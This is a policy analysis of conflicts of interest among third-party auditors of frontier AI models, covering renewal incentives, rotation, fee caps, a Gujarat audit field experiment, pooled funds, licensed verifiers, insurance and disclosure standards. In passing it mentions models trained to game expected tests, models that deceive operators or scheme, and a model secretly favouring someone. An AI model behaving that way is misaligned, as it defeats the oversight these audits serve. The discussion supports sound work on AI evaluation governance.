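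A developer could instead remain free to change auditors but have to publish its reasons. Similarly, American public companies that replace a financial auditor must disclose recent disagreements with it, and the old auditor then states publicly whether it accepts the company's account. For AI, the rule should cover contracts that expire, since otherwise a developer could avoid it by not renewing. The rule's main weakness is that a developer can hide its real reason behind a common one, such as "our needs have changed." Publication could also increase the pressure on a small auditor, because a developer that calls its work poor may deter other clients. The auditor therefore needs a right of reply that the confidentiality clause does not block.

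Rotation sets a limit on how long one auditor can serve, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for auditors of the largest online platforms. If the limit is five yearly reports and the other numbers stay the same, the pull shrinks as the limit approaches:

| Report | Years of work still possible | Value of renewal | Pull towards a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | $442,800 | $177,000 |
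| Second | 3 | $366,000 | $146,000 |
| Third | 2 | $270,000 | $108,000 |
| Fourth | 1 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Fifth | 0 | $0 | $0 |

When the expected loss from exposure is $100,000, honesty is the better financial choice only for the last two reports. A single five-year term, with no renewal and no dismissal over a finding, would keep the prospect of renewal from influencing any of the five. This rule is stronger than rotation or a long contract alone, but it has the drawbacks of both.

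There is some evidence that long relationships are a problem. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or game the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds. Causation may partly run the other way, since a company that happens to get a generous rating has a reason to stay.

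Gaming is a particular concern in AI because, after several audits, a developer may know which tests to expect and train its models to do well on them. A new auditor with different tests would help, but it would need months to learn the developer's systems, and every change of auditor lets another group of outsiders see trade secrets. With so few qualified organisations, the old auditor might also return after one cycle, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

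Replacing only the lead auditor is cheaper than replacing the whole audit organisation. It limits the influence of friendships between individuals, but the organisation still wants its contract renewed.

### Caps on fee dependence

Fee dependence is the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. If a listed company or other public-interest client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the accountants' code of ethics requires the firm to consider an outside review of its audit before signing. After five such years, the firm generally has to give up the audit. Brundage and colleagues report that the benchmark in other fields is typically 10% or 15%.

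In the model, a client's share of the auditor's income matters because an auditor with more clients has more to lose from exposure, while a $300,000 pull is the same whether the client provides 5% of that income or 50%. Suppose each client is worth $750,000 and exposure of one false report would drive away all the others. At a 5% chance of exposure, each of those other clients adds $37,500 to the expected loss. The auditor needs at least nine other clients before that loss exceeds $300,000, so no client can provide more than 10% of its income. This matches the accountants' benchmark only by coincidence, since other inputs would give a different cap. Another, simpler reason for a cap is that a firm that would close without one client would find it hard to risk upsetting that client.

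An auditor that specializes in frontier AI would struggle to comply, because it would need at least seven clients to keep each one under 15% of its income, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for this reason. They add that an auditor could stay below it more easily by serving other AI companies or doing work other than audits. Doing other work could worsen the conflict of interest if the auditor sells consulting to the developers it audits, so the cap should count all income from a developer, not just audit fees.

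The cap also favours large firms, which may meet it too easily. Even if Accenture received $200 million a year in fees from Anthropic, that would be under 1% of its revenue. But Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership. Managers at Faculty could depend heavily on a client that provides little of the parent company's revenue. A sensible cap would apply to the business unit as well.

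Caps on fees do nothing about auditors that take no fees. METR's fee dependence on OpenAI is zero, however much it needs OpenAI's models.

### Other business with the same client

An auditor that also sells consulting to a developer has a second contract to lose. Suppose the consulting earns it $600,000 a year and continues each year with probability 0.8, which makes it worth $3 million in expectation. If a critical report lowers the chance of keeping that work by 10 percentage points, the auditor's financial incentive to avoid criticism grows by $300,000.

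Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between audits and consulting, as in financial auditing and European aviation certification. One kind of boundary forbids the auditor to sell advice on the systems it will test, because it would then be judging its own work. The other kind limits all business between the auditor and the developer, including business unrelated to the audit, and is the only one that covers the $300,000.

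The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter favour the broader limit, under which embedded evaluation organisations should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. The letter came out on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the partnership seems unlikely to meet the letter's condition.

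Anthropic's test of financial and operational independence is looser. Accenture could pass it, at least financially, because it is large. But Accenture also helps other businesses deploy AI and has itself adopted Claude on a large scale, so a report that Claude is unsafe could embarrass it. Anthropic could also reward Accenture with lower prices or early access to features, in addition to audit fees. A test of dependence alone would not cover the risk that these ties make Accenture lenient, though they don't show that it will be.

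Stanciuc also reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. That is a fair defence of the payment, but not of the other business.

A broad limit on other business with the developer could exclude nearly all large consultancies and leave the work to a few small nonprofits, because most large consultancies probably use or resell models from several frontier developers. A firm that had to choose between auditing and consulting might well give up the audit, because consulting often pays more. One compromise would be to let such firms run well-defined technical tests while an organisation without commercial ties writes the overall judgement.

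### Access to the next model

For nonprofits that refuse payment, the prospect of future access creates much of the same incentive that a renewal fee creates for a company. A group that can study unreleased models can publish research that nobody else can, which helps it attract staff and donations. Access is therefore a form of payment in kind, and the renewal model applies once m includes the yearly value of access to the organisation.

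In some ways, future access is a stronger incentive than money. An auditor can replace a lost fee with another client's, but only OpenAI can provide access to its next model. The incentive also affects people who don't care about money. An evaluator who believes her presence makes AI safer may soften a finding today so that she can evaluate a more dangerous model next year, and the more she cares about safety, the stronger this incentive becomes.

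Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on assessors: because developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw, assessors may avoid findings or disclosures that could make them lose access. Older kinds of audit have a similar problem, but mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators partly reduce it.

AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, does little about this. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard cannot address the use of future access to influence current evaluations. He gives the example of an evaluator who worries that the developer will never invite him back unless his report is glowing, and notes that no specific item on the checklist would catch this. He is right about the gap, but it is not clear how to word such an item, because nearly all evaluators would say yes if asked whether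 they would like to be invited back.

However, a developer that dropped a respected group after a harsh report would attract suspicion, and it needs respected groups to make its audits convincing. Assessors do sometimes complain in public, as Apollo's head of research did during its OpenAI pilot. But complaining about access is easier than reporting that a flagship model is dangerous, and a little-known group could lose its access without anyone noticing.

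A contract can reduce an auditor's incentive to please the developer. The developer could promise access to every model it trains in the next three years, on the same terms whatever the auditor reports. This would protect the auditor from outright exclusion during that time, but a displeased developer could still answer slowly, offer less help from staff or refuse requests the contract had not anticipated. Auditors can publish a list of refused requests, as Transluce plans to do, but slow and grudging cooperation is hard to document this way.

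When the three years end, the developer again decides whether to renew. A permanent right of access would solve that problem, but the developer could then never replace a bad auditor. So as long as the developer decides who gets access next, no ordinary contract term can entirely remove the auditor's incentive to please it.

Developers still usually evaluate their own AI models or choose the vendors that do. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims rely entirely on these evaluations. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test some models.

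## Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Anthropic, for example, picked Accenture to evaluate its models and pays the firm directly. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the legal scholar Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation of its models will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends partly on who holds these three powers, because each creates a different conflict of interest.

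| Power that someone else takes over | Conflict that disappears | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The developer can't shop for a lenient one | The developer can delay payment or refuse to renew |
| Paying the auditor | The developer can't tie the fee to the result or hold it back | Auditors still need the developer to pick them |
| Renewing the auditor | A harsh report no longer costs the auditor next year's work | The developer can pick a lenient auditor at the start |

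In the renewal model, the auditor's incentive to write a favourable report is proportional to p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is its chance of renewal after a favourable report and p₂ is its chance after a critical one. If whoever decides on renewal ignores the findings, the two chances are equal and the incentive is zero, however much the client is worth to the auditor.

Moving all three powers away from the developer leaves some conflicts in place. The auditor may own the developer's shares, hope for a job there, sell it consulting or need its cooperation to see the next model. The body that takes over the powers will also have its own interests.

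### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on having someone else choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Even so, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200–300. That was less than the cost of taking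 the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for audits by private firms. Most were textile factories. Random assignment put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
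2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

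Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. The old system was badly corrupted. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the re-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 points under the new one.

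About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it did so in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad report could bring a severe penalty. The average fall in pollution is also somewhat sensitive to extreme readings, and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% count for less.

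### Which part did the work

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. However, several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain that difference. The extra income alone cannot explain it either, since a firm that earned more from the new system also had that money when it audited plants under the old one. The same firms told the truth more often when their incentives changed, which suggests that honesty does not depend mainly on an auditor's character.

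Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Relative to the old system, reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Something else could have caused the rise, since all auditors in the new system started on accuracy pay at the same time. But they had reported more pollution than auditors in the old system from the first season, before accuracy pay began, so assignment, flat fees and re-checks must together have had some effect.

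There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks improved accuracy. Late in the trial, audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that colleges could re-check those plants too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win work, even if a pool paid the fees. The trial is therefore good evidence for the combined measures, but it doesn't show that an AI audit fund would work if developers still chose their auditors.

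Pay for accuracy is technically a contingent fee, because the amount an auditor earned could depend on the number they reported. It is harmless here because it rewarded agreement with an independent measurement, whatever that measurement showed. A ban on contingent fees for AI auditors could sensibly allow such pay, as long as neither the developer nor the auditor controls the re-check.

### A market with few developers and few auditors

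Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in the two years of the trial. Frontier AI has fewer auditors, and many are not interchangeable. A group that specialises in biological risks cannot replace Apollo in a test for scheming.

A lottery can still help when the pool is small. Suppose three auditors are qualified for a job and one is lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick the lenient one every year. With a yearly draw, it would have a 1 in 27 chance of getting that auditor three years in a row, and each auditor would expect a third of the work whatever it reported. If only one auditor is qualified, a draw changes nothing, but having someone else pay would still help.

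Yearly draws would also waste a lot of effort, because a new auditor needs months to learn a frontier developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing. They also note that a concentrated market can make auditors protect their reputations more carefully, even when clients hire them directly. But they say recent American history suggests that concern for reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

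Re-checks are harder to copy in AI auditing. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent AI auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its operators. A second team could at least rerun a sample of the tests behind that judgement. This is easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a developer can store the exact version of the model that the first team tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the second team would need the right skills, access to a confidential model and no stake in the first team's success, and few teams meet all three conditions.

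The effect would probably not be the same size for frontier AI auditors. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented readings, and there is no comparable evidence about AI auditors. If AI auditors' bias mostly takes the form of softer wording or a shorter search for problems, a new payment system would have less to correct, and any improvement would be harder to measure.

### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been roughly $10–50 million for the top companies in mid-2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set the criteria for assessors, choose and pay them, and move them to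 another company after a fixed period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

Developers who pay into a shared pool could become the auditors' joint client. If five companies contribute equally, each provides 20% of the funding, and one that dislikes a report can threaten to withdraw its money. They also share an interest in lenient audits across the industry. The Gujarat trial doesn't show whether a pool funded by the audited companies would avoid these problems, because the researchers raised the money themselves instead of relying on the plants.

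An independent administrator only partly solves the problem, because it would also have reason to avoid losing a fifth of its budget if a company withdrew. A legal duty to contribute would work better because no company could threaten to withdraw. The nonprofit structure is also meant to ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their resources.

The fund could also be too small to matter much. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture alone averages at least $200 million a year. If developers continued to commission most audits themselves, the fund's reports would be a few among many that developers had paid for. The fund could choose an auditor, but it would take a law or a binding contract to make a developer give that auditor useful access.

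### Assignment by a public body

The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and match auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they would no longer choose the auditor.

Because the fees are opt-in, a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out of the scheme. Customers might treat its absence as a warning, but only if most of its competitors had joined. A mandatory scheme would avoid this problem but would be much harder to get through Congress.

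Officials could also abuse the power to assign auditors, for example by sending a gentle auditor to a developer they favoured and a harsh one to its rival. The Federation of American Scientists itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions and growing partisan influence are eroding federal agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. A public draw from a published list would make such favouritism much harder, although officials would still control who got onto the list. In Gujarat the researchers ran the draw, so the trial is evidence for random assignment but not for assignment at an official's discretion.

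Developers will reasonably want to reject an auditor that also works for a competitor or is careless with secrets. But if three firms are qualified and a developer can reject two without explanation, it is choosing its own auditor again. So the developer should have to give a reason that the clearinghouse accepts.

### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed private body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the main proposals have the state choose safety outcomes and license IVOs, which compete to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom turned a related version into model legislation. California and Connecticut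 have enacted forms of it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers.

Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for verification that would attract engineers and security researchers to work outside the labs, which now employ most of the experts. This matters because every other proposal also needs qualified auditors.

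However, the Institute for Law & AI points out that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs. IVOs would then compete to give developers what they want, which may be an easy pass as much as technical skill. An IVO that failed many applicants would lose business to more lenient ones.

Licensing auditors protects readers only if the licensing body regularly tests their work and withdraws licences when that work is bad. Supervision is the usual reply to concerns about auditors paid by the companies they audit. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN concedes that people will always suspect partiality in a "pay-for-play business", and says that accreditors are needed to make sure auditors follow the rules. In Gujarat, the regulator licensed auditors and could strike them off, yet plants still bought false reports. The regulator hardly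 reviewed the reports because it believed they were unreliable.

A state could license auditors without letting developers choose among them. For example, it could license ten IVOs, assign them by lottery and pay them from a levy. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) treat financial independence as one of the main open design questions. They warn that legislation and companies are both moving faster than institutional design, as companies "rush to ink agreements with their chosen evaluators."

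Kalkar and colleagues also object that most current schemes focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. They want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need verification, and they want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined. Scope also matters for conflicts of interest, because a verifier can please its client without falsifying anything if it agrees to test the safest use and lets the client advertise the result as a verdict on the whole product.

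### Insurers who bear the loss

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the risk, or hire an auditor to do so, and would lose its own money if the assessment understated the risk.

Suppose a policy pays out $1 billion after an accident that has a 1% chance each year. The expected payout is $10 million a year. If the auditor puts the chance at 0.1%, the insurer might charge only $1 million and would lose $9 million a year on average. If the auditor puts it at 2%, the insurer might ask for $20 million and lose the customer to a competitor. (These numbers are invented and leave out the insurer's costs and profit.) The insurer therefore wants an accurate auditor, while a developer that hires its own may prefer a lenient one.

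Insurers may not be able to do this yet. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their customers run, what customers use them for, or whether customers' claimed safety controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers priced the risk without getting the verification they needed to reduce it. Some insurers want less exposure to AI. Tech Policy Press relays a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

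Part of this objection concerns the many businesses that use AI. A few frontier developers would be easier to inspect, and if the law required them to have insurance, an insurer could demand access before selling them a policy. The Institute for Law & AI also argues that insurers can have better incentives than the people they insure. A homeowner has little financial reason to care that a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street benefits from every fire prevented. An insurer that covered both developers and the businesses using their models might likewise gain more from a safety test than any one of them would.

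The worst accidents could bankrupt the insurer. An insurer with $5 billion in capital loses no more in a $500 billion disaster than in a $5 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish the two. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover disaster losses itself and require developers of large models to participate, charging them according to their risk. A government can absorb a much bigger loss than an insurer can. But as Trout acknowledges, it could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, so the financial incentive fails for the risks where many frontier auditors think their work matters most.

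Insurance also covers only harms that somebody can claim for. If a hiring tool is slightly unfair to thousands of applicants who never find out, the insurer may pay nothing and has no reason to look for the bias. Someone else would have to pay for fairness audits.

### Government auditors

Government testers do not need the developer's fee and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. A legislature could also give them a legal right to see a model, which private funds and donors cannot secure for the auditors they pay.

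In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models without such a right. Tech Policy Press notes that it works through voluntary agreements with developers, concentrates on national security, and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" within government. An agency that depends on companies' goodwill and is supposed to maintain good relations with them has some of the same reasons as a private auditor to avoid offending them.

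Governments also have an interest in the result. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the possibility that a model used across government secretly favours somebody. The executive branch would have good reason to catch a model that favoured its developer or a foreign state, but no reason to look for one that favoured the executive branch itself. This objection is strongest when the evaluation is secret. The Cato Institute (2026) complained in August that the White House's evaluation framework would not disclose its criteria, the companies it covered or the identities of its "trusted partners".

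A government could put the auditors outside the executive branch, for example in an office that reports to the legislature, and publish their methods wherever security allows. Tests by several governments would also help, since they may not share the same biases. These measures would help little if all the governments wanted the same company to succeed, perhaps because they relied on its models for defence.

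### Donors as payers

Philanthropic donors already pay for much of the work at nonprofits such as METR and Transluce. They don't need a certificate and can support research that no developer would commission. But they also choose whom to fund and whether to renew, so the renewal model applies to them. If a $5 million yearly grant has an 80% chance of renewal each year, a finding that lowers the next renewal's chance to 70% costs the auditor $2.5 million in expectation.

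*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves. Funding for the outside evaluators was concentrated, more than chance would explain, in a few recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The grants can be very large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists $22.7 million on its *Funders* page from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

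Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this money compromises the evaluators' independence. His post of 28 November examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and the argument has four steps:

1. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources.
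2. Those charities fund, and sometimes help to create, the organisations that evaluate AI companies.
3. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.
4. A reasonable outsider who knew this would trust the evaluations less, which is the test that METR's own conflict-of-interest policy uses.

He illustrates the last step by asking how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded evaluators called "Cleaner Futures".

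He expects critics to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charities and that former employees have sold their shares, and he answers that the problem is structural, whatever the individuals intend. The point about former employees is stronger, because selling shares removes the direct financial interest. Donating them stops the donor from profiting personally, but if the charity keeps them, its future budget rises and falls with the developer's share price. A charity with $1 billion in a developer's shares would lose $10 million if a damning report cut the price by 1%, which could be more than it gave the evaluator that year.

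Bak-Coleman's claim is about the appearance of a conflict of interest, and his case for it is strong. He does not show that a donor ever changed a finding, and a map of connections could not show it. The direction of any bias is also less clear than the oil comparison suggests. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming reports, and a donor with shares in one developer may gain from criticism of another. In his second post, Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. Donors can also influence which questions evaluators ask. An evaluator whose funders care mostly about extinction may do honest work on bioweapons but never examine unfair hiring tools.

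Some people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum responded to the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum's earlier open letter doesn't address his objection either. It says that developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators and that no payment should depend on findings, but a donor who owns shares in a developer could meet both conditions. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, which is a weaker safeguard if the same few donors fund them all.

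Evaluators have partly answered the charge in other ways. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, while Transluce accepts them and publishes the totals. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The policy rules out funding that gives a funder editorial control or forbids a line of research. This prevents direct interference, but Transluce could still worry about losing next year's donations. If Anthropic's employees counted as one client, their share would be about twice the accountants' 15% threshold. How worrying that is depends on how many employees donated.

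There is also a case for such donors, who may be better informed than any others. Miles Brundage, who led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*, raised $7.5 million for AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, partly from employees of AI companies. According to The Decoder, he says these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some surely do, but good motives do not remove the conflict, because an employee can sincerely want stricter audits and still own shares that would fall after a bad result.

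Refusing all money linked to AI would leave many evaluators short of funds, at least until a levy or public funding replaces it. Until then, an evaluator can limit how much it takes from any one donor or group of colleagues, and ask for several years' money in advance. An endowment would protect its independence more, because the donor could not withdraw the money later. A gift of $100 million could support about $4 million of work a year. The evaluator would have to sell any AI shares in the gift, because otherwise its budget would depend on the companies it audits.

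## What disclosing a conflict achieves

Transluce accepts donations from AI companies' employees and publishes the totals. Disclosure like this tells the people who rely on an audit about an interest that might sway it, so they can decide how much it matters. It doesn't remove the interest, which would require refusing a donation, selling shares or taking someone off the audit.

In the earlier model, disclosing a conflict does not directly reduce B, the auditor's gain from a false favourable report, as removing the conflict would. Disclosure may raise q, the chance of exposure, because sceptics look harder at a report from an auditor with known ties. With the same invented figures as before (B = $200,000 and L = $2 million), raising q from 5% to 8% increases the expected loss from $100,000 to $160,000, so the false report is still profitable.

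Disclosure can also change how much readers believe the report. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are safe and 20 are not. An independent auditor passes 76 of the safe models and 4 of the unsafe ones, so 5% of the models it passes are unsafe. A conflicted auditor passes 78 of the safe models and 10 of the unsafe ones, so 11% of the models it passes are unsafe. A reader who doesn't know about the conflict will underestimate the danger of a passed model by more than half. Of the models each auditor fails, 83% of the conflicted auditor's are unsafe, compared with 80% of the independent auditor's, so a critical report deserves slightly more trust when the auditor has ties to the developer.

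But no disclosure gives the reader these pass rates. A reader who learns that the auditor owns shares in the developer knows which way the auditor is probably biased, but has to guess by how much.

### What a useful disclosure contains

A useful disclosure includes who has the interest, what it is, how large it is, how long it has lasted and what the auditor did about it. For example, an auditor might write, "Our lead tester has held about $40,000 of the developer's shares since March 2024. She helped to choose the tests but did not score the results." Readers learn almost nothing from "The auditor has commercial relationships with some AI developers", which is true of much of the field.

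The size of a financial interest matters because someone with $400 of shares and someone with $400,000 would both answer "yes" on a yes-or-no form. For organisations, a percentage of income is usually more informative than a sum, since $1 million is a negligible share of Accenture's income but could be a small nonprofit's whole budget.

Competing interests can still influence people after they end, so scientific journals also count interests from a set period in the past. Bak-Coleman cites the journal PNAS, which counts those from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

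A general disclosure policy helps, but it can't replace a statement about the particular engagement. SecureBio, for instance, says that in some engagements with for-profit firms it requests funding to cover the cost of the assessment. Anyone relying on a single report would also want to know whether SecureBio requested funding for that assessment and how much the firm paid.

Readers need the last item, what the auditor did about the conflict, to know whether the auditor managed the conflict or only disclosed it. It is also the easiest item to leave out, because the auditor may have done nothing.

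### AEF-1

The main standard for disclosure by AI evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which also covers independence, access and transparency. The AI Evaluator Forum published version 1 on 4 December 2025. Kalkar and colleagues list Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster as its first three authors. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, and METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules that apply to them. They know the work well, but they also had a reason not to write a rule that their own organisations would fail.

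Section 2.2 of AEF-1 rules out one kind of conflict of interest altogether. It requires that the system provider, meaning the developer, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An OpenAI subsidiary can't meet this condition when it tests an OpenAI model, even if it fully discloses the relationship.

Section 2.4 covers conflicts that fall short of control, which the evaluator only has to disclose. The general condition is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Under this condition, item 3 covers equity, including a stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Item 5 covers staff on the evaluation who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

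A checklist at the back turns the conditions into questions, which the evaluator answers about itself and publishes with its findings. METR has done this in its own reports, and Transluce plans to do it for its OpenAI pilot. The checklist makes reports easier to compare, and because the answers are definite, others can later hold a false one against the evaluator. But an answer can be literally true and still leave out what matters. Bak-Coleman found that in its assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock-market listing, METR answered "No" under simultaneous employment although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He appears to have learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures in the same report. If so, readers did get the information, but not from that answer.

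### When a competitor owns part of the auditor

Bak-Coleman criticizes section 2.2 for barring only the company under test from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaking that section. AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stakes but would not expressly forbid the arrangement.

A competitor's influence would probably make a report too harsh. This is a safety problem because customers could switch to a rival model that is no safer, and the developer would have a good excuse to dismiss a true finding. An auditor working inside the company also sees trade secrets that a competitor who owned the auditor would want.

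The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology combine disclosure with partial recusal on their guideline panels. They treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one the guidelines discuss. According to Bak-Coleman, a member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

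Bak-Coleman's AI example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic and now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it to comply with AEF-1, but section 2.2 would not prevent the assessment. He notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example therefore shows that the gap is more than hypothetical, but not that a rival has used it.

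Two features of AEF-1 make the gap less serious. First, the general duty in section 2.4 covers any relevant potential conflict, whether or not a specific item mentions it. An evaluator that is controlled by a rival, or that recently worked for the developer, could not honestly claim to have met that duty by disclosing only what the checklist lists. Second, the standard sets minimum conditions, so meeting it was never supposed to prove that an evaluator has no conflicts.

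These are decent replies, but neither fully answers him. A general duty leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, and people are bad at judging their own conflicts, which is why specific questions are needed. Even a minimum standard should cover control by a direct competitor, because that problem is obvious. Extending section 2.2 to competitors would take a few words.

The forum's later letter on embedded evaluators uses broader language. It says that evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", and the plural covers rivals too. It also says that they should "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, whereas the general condition in AEF-1 requires only disclosure. But it is an open letter about embedded work, and it is unclear whether a small investor counts as an owner. Anthropic's own criterion is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating,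 which an evaluator owned outright by OpenAI could satisfy.

A workable rule would bar frontier developers from controlling an auditor and require auditors to disclose smaller stakes, including the percentage and any board seat or veto. A rival developer with 1% of the shares and no special rights can't tell the auditor what to write. Banning every such stake would also exclude start-ups like Goodfire from a field that has few qualified auditors.

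### Audit cards

AEF-1 sets conditions for an evaluation to meet. Auditors can instead describe the circumstances of an evaluation and let readers judge them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this, which could be a separate document or part of an existing report. Its six parts cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Throughout, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

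Conflicts of interest belong mainly under "integrity", which covers how the auditor was chosen and paid, including the source of the money and any incentives attached to it. Disclosing how the auditor was chosen is valuable because a developer can seek out a lenient auditor even if it pays nothing. The part on identity covers auditors' backgrounds, which the proposal would let them anonymise and aggregate for privacy. That is reasonable for a large team. In a team of three, "one member has worked for the developer" gives readers enough information, but colleagues will know exactly who it is.

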